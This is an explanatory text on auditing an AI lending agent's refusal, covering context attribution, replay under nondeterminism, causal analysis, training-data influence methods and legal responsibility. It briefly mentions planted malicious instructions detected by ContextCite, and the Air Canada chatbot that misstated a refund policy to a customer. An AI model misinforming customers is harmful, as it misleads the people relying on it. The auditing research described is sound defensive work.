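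The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one passage, measures how much less probable the original response becomes, puts the passage back and moves on to the next. A context of 98 sentences needs 98 tests. The method also misses the influence of repeated information. If the income threshold appears in both the policy and a summary of it, removing either one leaves the threshold in the other, so both may score close to zero.

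ContextCite removes many passages at once:

1. It chooses random subsets of the passages to keep.
2. For each subset, it measures *f*, the probability that the model would give the original response.
3. It fits the formula log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *vᵢ* is 1 if passage *i* stayed in and 0 if it did not.
4. It uses each weight *wᵢ* as the score of passage *i*.

The fitting technique assumes that only a few passages matter, so it sets most weights to zero. In one example, this let ContextCite score 98 sentences with 32 tests. With the same number of tests, it matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods on summaries and question answering. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, it ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. Some of the random subsets leave out both copies of a duplicated threshold,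 so each copy gets part of the credit. But the formula only adds up separate effects, so it cannot show that either copy alone would have been enough.

Gradient saliency is faster because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token. The gradient measures how much a slight change in the numbers that represent a token would affect the response's score. Like probing, gradient saliency requires access to the model's internals.

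All three methods can only suggest causes. Deleting the old lending policy leaves the agent with no policy at all, but the applicant wants to know what would have happened under the current one. The methods also cannot detect the model upgrade, because the model is not part of the context. The investigator has to find the upgrade in the timeline and add it to the list of candidate causes.

### Different questions about the same action

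Investigators may need to ask several questions about one action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline's agent that cancels a reservation. An auditor who asks which policy governed the cancellation needs to see a clause in the agent's instructions, while one who asks where the reservation number came from needs to see the customer's message. In the invented loan case, the same two questions would lead to version 6 of the lending policy and to the data bureau's reply. A single ranking of "important" passages would not show which passage answers which question.

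Their method takes the auditor's question as an input. It uses a proxy, a small open model that reads the trace in place of the model that acted. The proxy has to choose between the agent's actual action and an alternative based on the question. For a policy question, the alternative is to wait until the agent has met any conditions in the policy. For a question about a number, it is to act without committing to that number. The method then scores each token *i* as

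*wᵢ* = *gᵢ* × exp(*rᵢ* / τ),

where *gᵢ* is the size of the gradient, *rᵢ* is the token's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much the similarity counts. It combines the token scores within each step, with a correction for length, and ranks the steps. The full system uses three proxies. If they disagree about the top step, another small model chooses from their leading candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated customer service and office work. The table shows how often each system found the right source on the 1,041 questions in the main test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the large commercial models they tried, but newer models may do better.

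| Question | Three proxies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The proxies' overall advantage over Claude is small, and the 95% intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% for the proxies and 57.3% to 63.6% for Claude). Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's questions because another source was plausible. Without those questions, the lead narrows to 2.5 points (70.4% against 67.9%).

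The differences between types of question are more useful to an investigator, who could use the proxies to find the governing policy and a large model to trace a number. Most of the proxies' mistakes on numbers came from choosing a step that reused the value instead of the step that introduced it. In one case, the agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order and then used it to update another order. The method named the update as the source. For the €31,000 income figure, searching the trace for its first appearance might be enough, unless the agent had converted the figure from a monthly amount.

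Liu and colleagues caution that their method traces the visible history of an action, not the acting model's internal computation. One of their results supports this, since proxies that behaved more like the acting model were not consistently better at finding the source. The method therefore seems to depend on how well the proxy reads the trace.

In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) treat an attribution as a hypothesis and have a second agent check it against the documents themselves. On 60 synthetic failures, their system found the faulty step in 72.7% of cases. Reading the documents also raised its accuracy from 33% to 83% in deciding whether a document was missing or wrong. They point out that an error may seem to come from an outdated document when the system prompt should have told the agent to check that the document was current. The lender may therefore need to correct the prompt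 even if the old policy caused the refusal.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

An agent may decide differently when rerun with nothing changed. Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically across runs, even when they fixed every setting under their control. They give three reasons: the model's word choice is partly random, the wrapper may assemble a slightly different context, and outside services may return different answers.

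Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, because the model then always chooses the highest-scoring token. Outputs can still vary because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

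Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how other customers' requests can affect this order. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the software divides up the additions. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

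Hardware can also change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders, which produces small differences in the results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that these differences are a particular problem for reasoning models, where an early change of wording can lead to a different line of reasoning. An agent could diverge further, because a slightly different search query may retrieve a different document.

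Engineers can make outputs repeatable by fixing the order of the additions. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 requests by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies mostly reserve the option for debugging and verification. The slowdown may shrink, since *CoRun* (2026) processed 15% to 324% more text than the earlier approach in the same time while keeping the output repeatable. Cooper and colleagues made the main calculations identical, to the last digit, on three types of processor.

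A lender that rents its model can use these techniques only if the provider offers them. With them, investigators could check whether the reconstructed context produced the recorded letter word for word. They would still need more than one run to establish a cause. If the output never varies, they would learn no more from sending the same request 200 times than from sending it once, and a different document might change a decision that was already close. Investigators would therefore have to vary something that should not matter, such as the random seed at a normal temperature, to see how consistently each version of the policy led to a refusal.

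### Designing a replay

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) recommends recording exactly what a replay holds fixed, including the case, model, prompts, tools and stopping rules. A *live rerun* lets the agent call its tools again, so the result may reflect changes in the outside world, while a *controlled replay* supplies stored tool responses. For the invented refusal, a live rerun could mislead reviewers if the data bureau had since corrected the income figure, whereas a controlled replay would give the agent the original €31,000 each time.

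During a replay, the agent may request something it did not request the first time, so there will be no stored response to return. Investigators have to decide in advance whether to stop the run, return an error or query a saved copy of the database when this happens. They also need to reset the system between runs and disable any tool with outside effects, so that the replays do not send letters to the applicant.

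The log may record the wrong settings or decisions. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 earlier runs of financial agents and found that some logs listed a temperature of 0 although the request had not set one. The program also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the agent's answer, so some repeated decisions may have come from the program rather than the agent. If the lender's software recorded every unreadable answer as a refusal, the replay would overstate the refusal rate, so investigators should count unreadable answers separately.

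The current date can also affect the result. The template for one of Meta's Llama models inserts it into the system prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the changed date altered the responses to as many as 37.6% of the prompts, and the differences looked like an effect of the hardware. A replay of the refusal should therefore set the date to 14 May, especially if the agent compares it with a policy's effective date.

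Investigators also have to choose what to compare. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision every time in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, it decided three times to quarantine a faulty trading record but asked for human review only once. For the lender, the main outcome is whether the draft refuses the loan. Investigators should choose the outcome before the first run, so that they cannot later pick whichever measure shows a difference.

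A replay needs a baseline in which nothing changes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) call this baseline a paired placebo. They asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs by an agent in a simulated online shop and to replace one action in each run. They then restored the run to the point of that action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with the original action. The difference in success rates is the effect of the replacement.

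When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and repeated the agent's original action there, the run succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur. Without this baseline, they would have credited those successes to the diagnosis. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Some replacements did harm. In one case, the run succeeded in three of five attempts with the original action and in none with the replacement.

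A correction can work without identifying the original cause. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective intervention may come after the earliest mistake. At the lender, telling the approver to hold back the letter would have prevented the refusal, but it would not explain why the agent drafted a refusal. Testing a suspected cause means changing it and leaving everything else as it was.

### When the provider has retired a model version

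To replay the loan refusal, the lender needs the model version that drafted the letter, and to test the upgrade it also needs the previous version. Providers withdraw old versions, sometimes before a dispute begins. If the previous version is gone, the lender can still test the prompt and the document but cannot directly test the upgrade. If the version that drafted the letter is gone too, the lender can no longer run the baseline.

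If investigators substitute a newer model for the original, they should report the result as a test of the newer model. If the newer model refused the loan under the old policy and approved it under the current one, this would be some evidence that the old policy was likely to produce refusals. It would not establish how the original model behaved, and it would provide no evidence about the effect of upgrading the model.

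The lender could prepare by signing a contract that keeps each model version available for testing until the deadline for complaints has passed. It could also run a sample of past applications through the old and new models before every upgrade and keep the results. These would show whether refusals had risen in general, but might not cover this applicant's circumstances. If the lender used an open model, it could store a copy with the software that ran it. Without such arrangements, it should run the replay as soon as a complaint arrives, whether or not the law entitles the applicant to demand one.

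### Replaying the loan refusal

In the invented case, suppose the provider still offers both versions of the model. The investigators rebuild the context from the lender's documents, use stored tool responses and run each of four conditions 200 times. They mix the order of the runs so that a change at the provider cannot affect only one condition.

| Condition | Refusals in 200 runs | Rate | Fall from baseline | 95% interval for the fall |
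| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded | 164 | 82% | – | – |
| Previous model | 150 | 75% | 7 points | −1 to 15 |
| Previous system prompt | 158 | 79% | 3 points | −5 to 11 |
| Current policy document | 22 | 11% | 71 points | 64 to 78 |

Each interval comes from the formula

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ is the baseline refusal rate, *p*₂ is the rate in the changed condition and *n* is 200. For the previous model, the square root comes to about 0.041. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.08, so the interval is 7 points plus or minus 8.

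The policy document made the difference. Replacing version 6 with version 7 cut refusals from 82% to 11%, a fall too large to plausibly be due to chance. Making three comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm, but the interval for the fall, widened to allow for this, still runs from 63 to 79 percentage points.

The replay did not settle whether the recent upgrade made a difference, because the interval includes both zero and increases in refusals of up to 15 points. If the true effect were 7 points, the investigators would need about 540 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The lender would be wrong to tell the applicant that the upgrade had no effect. The same applies to the revised prompt.

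The baseline also checks the reconstruction. Since the log does not include the assembled context, the investigators may have put its parts in the wrong order or left something out. A refusal rate of 82% is consistent with the recorded refusal. If the rebuilt context had produced a refusal in only 2% of runs, they would have had reason to suspect that something was missing.

Suppose, as before, that an income of €31,000 qualifies under version 7 but not under version 6. The agent then also applied the old policy wrongly in 36 baseline runs and the current policy wrongly in 22 runs. Replacing the document would not fix these errors, which might come from the wording of the prompt, a limit on the model's ability or something in its training data.

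### Causes that act together

Each test in the table changes one thing, so the replay could miss causes that act together. For example, the new model and the new prompt might each be enough to make the agent much stricter. Restoring the old version of one would leave the other change in place, so refusals would hardly fall in either test, even if the two changes together had greatly increased them.

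To check whether the two changes had a combined effect, the investigators need a fifth condition with both the old model and the old prompt. If about 150 of 200 runs still ended in refusal, there would be little sign of one. If only 80 (40%) did, the two changes together would account for 42 percentage points, although the separate tests found 7 and 3.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide this combined effect between the two changes. It averages the effect of adding each change across every possible order. Starting from 40%, introducing the new model first raises the refusal rate to 79%, an increase of 39 points. Introducing it after the new prompt raises the rate from 75% to 82%, an increase of 7 points. The model's share is the average of the two, 23 points. The prompt's share is (35 + 3)/2 = 19 points, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 42 points.

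Testing steps one at a time can also exaggerate their effects. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) considers a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so separate tests make each look fully responsible. Shapley estimates instead divide the total effect among the steps. In an artificial example where the true total effect was 0.91, they were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. In the loan case, retrieving the old policy and failing to check it may combine in this way. If a working check would also have cut refusals by about 70 points, adding this to the document's 71 points would give far more than the 82% to be explained.

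Shah tested the method on small artificial systems whose causes were known in advance, so there is little evidence of how it performs on real agents. The equal split is also a mathematical convention and does not show that the suppliers of the retriever and the checking component deserve equal blame.

Investigators can also test a step by having the same model make the decision again, without specifying a new action. Shah warns that this reruns every later step too. If investigators repeated step 1 of the refusal, reading the application, the draft at step 4 might change by chance, making step 1 look like a cause. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which repeating the decision still makes a detectable difference. This identifies the step where the agent became committed to the outcome, but it would not show which policy, prompt or model led it there.

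### Two causes that are each sufficient

Checking whether the outcome would have changed without a suspected cause fails when there are two causes and each is sufficient on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose the loan case were different, and the old policy required an income of €35,000 while the new prompt instructed the agent to refuse anyone with less than two years in their job. The applicant earns €31,000 and started work last year. Correcting only the policy or only the prompt would still lead to a refusal, so the test would rule out both as causes, although together they fully explain it.

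The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed this problem in 2005 with a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. In simplified form, an event was an actual cause of an outcome if:

- the event and the outcome both happened;
- the outcome would have changed without the event under some permitted setting of the other circumstances;
- no smaller part of the event would meet these conditions by itself.

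The definition limits which settings investigators may consider, but it permits some that did not occur. Investigators may therefore suppose that the new prompt had not contained the employment rule. The refusal would then depend on the old policy, so the policy counts as a cause. The prompt counts as a cause by the same reasoning. Halpern's later version allows the other circumstances to be held only at their actual values, which makes the policy and the prompt parts of one joint cause. Under either version, investigators would have to change both together to find the dependence.

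The definition also covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome but never ran. Suppose the lender had a separate filter that refused any approved applicant with an income below €32,000. With the current policy, the agent would have approved the loan and the filter would have refused it. The old policy still caused the actual refusal, because the filter never ran. If the investigators keep the filter inactive, as it actually was, changing the policy changes the outcome. A replay that stops at the agent's draft automatically leaves the filter out. To find out whether the applicant would have received the loan, the investigators must include the filter in the replay. The lender may need both answers, since the cause of the refusal determines what it should repair, and what would probably have happened otherwise affects what it owes the applicant.

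*CausalFlow* (2026) draws on Halpern and Pearl to assign responsibility to an agent's steps. It generates several alternatives to a step, reruns everything after it, and scores the step 1 if any alternative turns failure into success. The method leaves out the part of Halpern and Pearl's definition that deals with backups and overdetermination, because it tests only one step at a time and lets later steps change. A step can also score 1 by chance. In the baseline replay of the loan application, 18% of runs did not end in refusal, so investigators who tried five alternatives that had no effect would still see at least one run without a refusal about 63% of the time (1 − 0.82⁵).

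### From a refusal rate to one refusal

The replay measures how often the agent refuses the loan, but it can't show whether the document caused this particular refusal. The agent still refused in 11% of runs with the current policy, so it might have refused this applicant whichever document it had used.

The replay does set limits on how likely that is. Suppose each of 100 runs could be done twice with exactly the same chance events, once with the old policy and once with the current one, and that the old policy led to 82 refusals and the current policy to 11. Even if all 11 were among the 82, the other 71 would disappear under the current policy, so at least 71 of the 82 refusals, or about 87%, depended on the old policy. If none of the 11 were among the 82, all 82 depended on it.

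For the model upgrade, the same calculation gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the share of the upgraded model's refusals that depended on the upgrade. The upgraded model refused in 82 of every 100 runs and the previous model in 75, so the lowest figure is 7 out of 82. The highest is 25 out of 82, because all 25 runs in which the previous model did not refuse could be among those 82. If the upgrade prevented some refusals while causing others, it may have changed more individual cases than the average difference of 7 points suggests.

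These ranges treat the measured rates as exact, and accounting for sampling error would widen them. They also assume that the replay reproduced the original conditions and that it makes sense to ask how the same chance events would have turned out with a different document. More runs would measure the refusal rates more precisely, but could not alone show which individual refusals would have changed. To learn that, investigators would need to repeat the same random choices in both conditions, which Shah notes is hard to do once the model's contexts differ.

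## Tracing behaviour to training data

The hypothetical replay produced some wrongful refusals even with the current lending policy, and the model's training might explain them. Investigators who suspect the training data can trace where it came from, search it for matching text, or look for evidence that it influenced the refusals.

| Approach | Question | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
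| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | Which datasets went into the model? | The developer did or did not use certain material | Whether the material affected the decision |
| Matching | Which training texts resemble the output? | The same wording occurs in the training data | Whether the model would have written something else without it |
| Influence | Which examples changed the behaviour? | With retraining, that removing certain examples changes the behaviour | Without retraining, whether the estimate is right |

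None of these concerns the lending policy, which the agent retrieved at run time and which the replay has already tested.

### Provenance and text matching

Provenance is often most useful for ruling out explanations for a model's behaviour. If the newest document in the training data is older than version 7 of the lending policy, the model cannot have learned version 7 in training. Most developers keep details of their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data behind its OLMo models. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Only 1.6 billion of those tokens came from post-training, the last stage, in which developers teach a model how to respond to users.

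Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of this data for passages in a model's response. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
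4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. In a test on 98 conversations, the main steps averaged 4.46 seconds per response. Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that the tool also works with a newer model, Olmo 3.

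OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, or even as support for it. A phrase like "we are unable to offer you credit" probably occurs in thousands of documents, so finding it would reveal little about why the model refused an applicant. A match for an unusual false rule, such as a minimum income that neither policy contains, would be a better lead.

The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because small changes in wording prevent an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

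### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted slightly more. In the notation of Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the influence of example *z* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

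- *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example. Its gradient, ∇*L*, gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. Its inverse converts the example's push into a movement of the parameters. Where the rest of the data holds a parameter firmly in place, the same push moves it less.
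- *f* is the behaviour under investigation, such as the log-probability of a refusal. Its gradient converts the movement of the parameters into a change in that behaviour.

A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would increase *f*. Removing one of *N* examples lowers its weight by 1/*N*, so the predicted change in *f* is −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

A toy model with a single parameter, *θ*, predicts a loan's risk score as *θ* times the loan's size. It learns from three loans of sizes 1, 1 and 2 by minimising the average of ½(*θ* × size − score)². The best fit is *θ* = 2, so a new loan of size 1 gets a score of 2. The Hessian is the average squared size, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The gradient of the new loan's score, *f*, with respect to *θ* is 1.

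| Loan | Size | True score | Gradient of loss | Influence | Predicted change if removed | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.17 | +0.20 |
| B | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1.0 | +0.33 | +1.00 |

For loan B, the influence is −1 × ½ × (−3) = 1.5, and the predicted change is −1.5/3 = −0.5. The formula ranks B as the most influential loan, but removing C changes the score most. The formula treats the curvature as fixed, but removing C greatly reduces it because C accounts for four of the six units in the sum of squared sizes.

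With thousands of training examples, this error would usually be small, but applying the formula to language models causes others. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train a neural network that far.

### Cheaper approximations

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. To avoid this problem, *TRAK* (2023) uses gradient projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix. This produces a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. EK-FAC, another common method, replaces the full Hessian with small matrices for each layer of the model.

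Other methods follow the training run. If the model saw example *z* at step *s* and training ended at step *T*, the estimated change in the loss on a test answer from leaving *z* out of that step is

*η*ₛ ∇*ℓ*(*θ*_T)ᵀ [∏ (*I* − *η*ₜ*H*ₜ)] ∇*ℓ*(*θ*ₛ, *z*).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The last term is the example's gradient at the step when the model was trained on it. The product accounts for how each later step *t* changes the example's effect, and the first gradient converts the result into a change in loss on the test answer.

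Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of rerunning the training with the example left out of its step. Earlier versions assumed simple gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that also keeps running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects (1 would be a perfect match) from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a newer model, Llama 3.2-1B. The method needs the order of the training data and the model's states during training, so it works only if the developer kept them or can repeat the run.

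The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes full retraining as the ground truth but impractical in most settings. A fair test also needs a comparison run with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because losing any data can change a model.

### How well the methods find the right data

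Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They changed one property of the data at a time. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of the right documents, while another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

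BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names that were easy to search for. The gradient methods did badly partly because they averaged over whole documents, although only a few tokens contained the fact. They also gave little weight to tokens that the model already predicted confidently. Correcting both problems added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of documents found, depending on the method.

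Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained that pattern or fact. The best gradient method reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 scored 100%. The best gradient method did better than BM25 on two of the four grammatical patterns and on facts, but for facts it reached only 35% on one body of text and 26% on the other. Many of the other sentences were related, for example because they mentioned Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

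Different attribution methods can also point to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. It tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type, such as two gradient methods. Between types, it exceeded 65% only when one method used word matching and the other used text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). Schoenegger and Roth note that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The parties to a dispute should therefore agree on a method before anyone sees the results.

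### Whether removing the data changes the behaviour

Luo, Wang and colleagues studied four open models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions, using influence scores to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the answers in these examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting answers in random examples. The scores therefore identified relevant examples but did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

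Removing more training data does not necessarily reduce a behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less.

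Training on coding problems alone also produced the behaviours, though some were weaker and refusals did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of them before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier stage of the model, which fits this explanation. They used a small, low-compute form of fine-tuning, so the results may differ for full training.

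Filtering can work when the harmful data is narrow. In another test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which led the model to give harmful answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half the data in different ways:

| Selection method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
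| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC was barely better than chance at reducing the harm. Asking a language model to read the examples worked far better and needed no access to the trained model's weights.

### Scale and cost

Influence methods now run on very large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that ran the influence method EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 processors. Much of the saving comes from projection, which can reduce one layer's gradient in a 7-billion-parameter model from about 68 million numbers to 4,096.

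dattri-LLM processed about 84 training sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for the largest. Two competing libraries, LogIX and Bergson, processed 24 and 0.5 per second respectively on the smaller model. At these speeds, dattri-LLM would take about 20 minutes to process 100,000 fine-tuning examples of that length on the smaller model and about five hours on the largest.

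Scoring all of a model's pre-training data is still slow. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the library processed about 16 sequences per second on four processors. At that rate, scoring 4.6 trillion tokens would take almost 18 years. A developer could use more processors or score only a sample, but a sample might miss the relevant documents.

### What a deployer can do without the weights

A lender that rents its model has neither the weights nor the provider's training data, so it cannot run OLMoTrace or an influence function on that model. But if it fine-tuned the model through the provider's service, it should still have its own examples. Suppose the lender fine-tuned on 20,000 old decision letters. It could search them for the wording of the refusal and for the old income threshold, and have a language model flag letters that apply either policy wrongly. It could also fine-tune again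 without the flagged letters and compare the result with that of removing letters at random.

Before doing any of this, the lender should run the same cases on the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model wrongly refused the applicant under the current policy about as often as the fine-tuned model did in the replay, the letters would probably not be the cause. The lender should also check whether fine-tuning changed the decisions or only made the model better at following the format. Rosser and Lee found that their model gave usable answers only 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterwards. For some behaviours, counting only the usable answers removed the whole difference between the two versions.

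For everything earlier in the model's training, the lender depends on the provider's records. It should ask for:

- the datasets used at each stage, with their versions, sources and dates;
- the rules for filtering them;
- whether they included customers' data, and whose;
- what changed between one model version and the next.

In the invented case, the last item would show whether the upgrade nine days earlier involved new training data, but not whether that data affected the refusal. The lender could also fine-tune an open model on the same letters and calculate influence scores for it, but the scores would be evidence only about that model.

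### One dispute or many

For a single refusal, searching the fine-tuning data and testing the earlier model are usually worthwhile because both take little work. Influence scores are rarely worthwhile. Computing them for 20,000 letters might take minutes, but someone would then have to interpret the ranking and retrain the model to check it, and the lender can correct the refusal without knowing which letter led the model to make it.

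Tracing training data is easier to justify when the same problem affects many people. Suppose the lender's agent refuses applicants from one district more often than others with the same income and debts. The lender could test whether the agent treats the district differently by replaying applications with only the address changed, which requires no training data. Tracing could then help the lender find the source and repair it. If the gap appeared only after fine-tuning, investigators might suspect the decisions of one former branch, retrain the model without them, and measure the gap again over thousands of applications. Having many cases makes a modest change detectable and spreads the cost of the investigation.

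Research on open models already uses influence scores in this way. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty added up scores across training documents to find which kinds of text support a model's social reasoning. But in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) caution that the sum of individual scores does not equal the effect of removing the whole group. They cite an experiment on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues (2025), in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

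If the gap between districts already existed before fine-tuning, removing the branch's decisions would probably not close it. The lender would then need to change models, stop giving the agent the applicant's address, or get the provider to investigate its own data.

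## Establishing which organisation must answer

Replaying the hypothetical loan refusal traced most refusals to an outdated policy document, but it did not establish which organisation must answer to the applicant. Law and contracts assign that duty, sometimes to a company that did not cause the error. If the data bureau had supplied a wrong income figure, the lender would still have to explain the refusal, even though only the bureau could see where the figure came from.

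According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. There is still good reason to make the lender explain a refusal, because the applicant knows which company sent the letter but may never learn who supplied the model. This duty also gives the lender a reason to demand records from its suppliers before it signs their contracts.

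### Who may have to answer, and on what grounds

A party may have to answer because a statute imposes a duty on it, because it broke a contract, because it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or because it made a defective product. Control over the system is relevant to all of these because it helps a court decide who could have prevented the harm, and some statutes assign duties according to who has control.

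| Party | Part in the invented loan case | Likely grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender (deployer) | Chose the agent, revised the prompt and kept the old policy in its library | Statutory duties to the applicant, negligence |
| Model provider | Upgraded the model | Contract with the lender, product defect for some kinds of harm |
| Data bureau | Supplied the income figure | Data protection duties to the applicant, contract with the lender |
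| Supplier of the checking component, if separate | Supplied a check that did not look up the current version | Contract with the lender, product defect for some kinds of harm |
| Employee | Approved the letter | Employment contract with the lender |
| Applicant | Supplied the application | Contract or fraud law, if the information was false |

Contracts can decide which company finally bears a loss. For example, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by the AI agents they use. But the loan applicant did not sign the lender's contract with its model provider, so that contract cannot remove the lender's duties to the applicant. At most, it lets the lender recover money from the provider.

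### The defence that the system acted by itself

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

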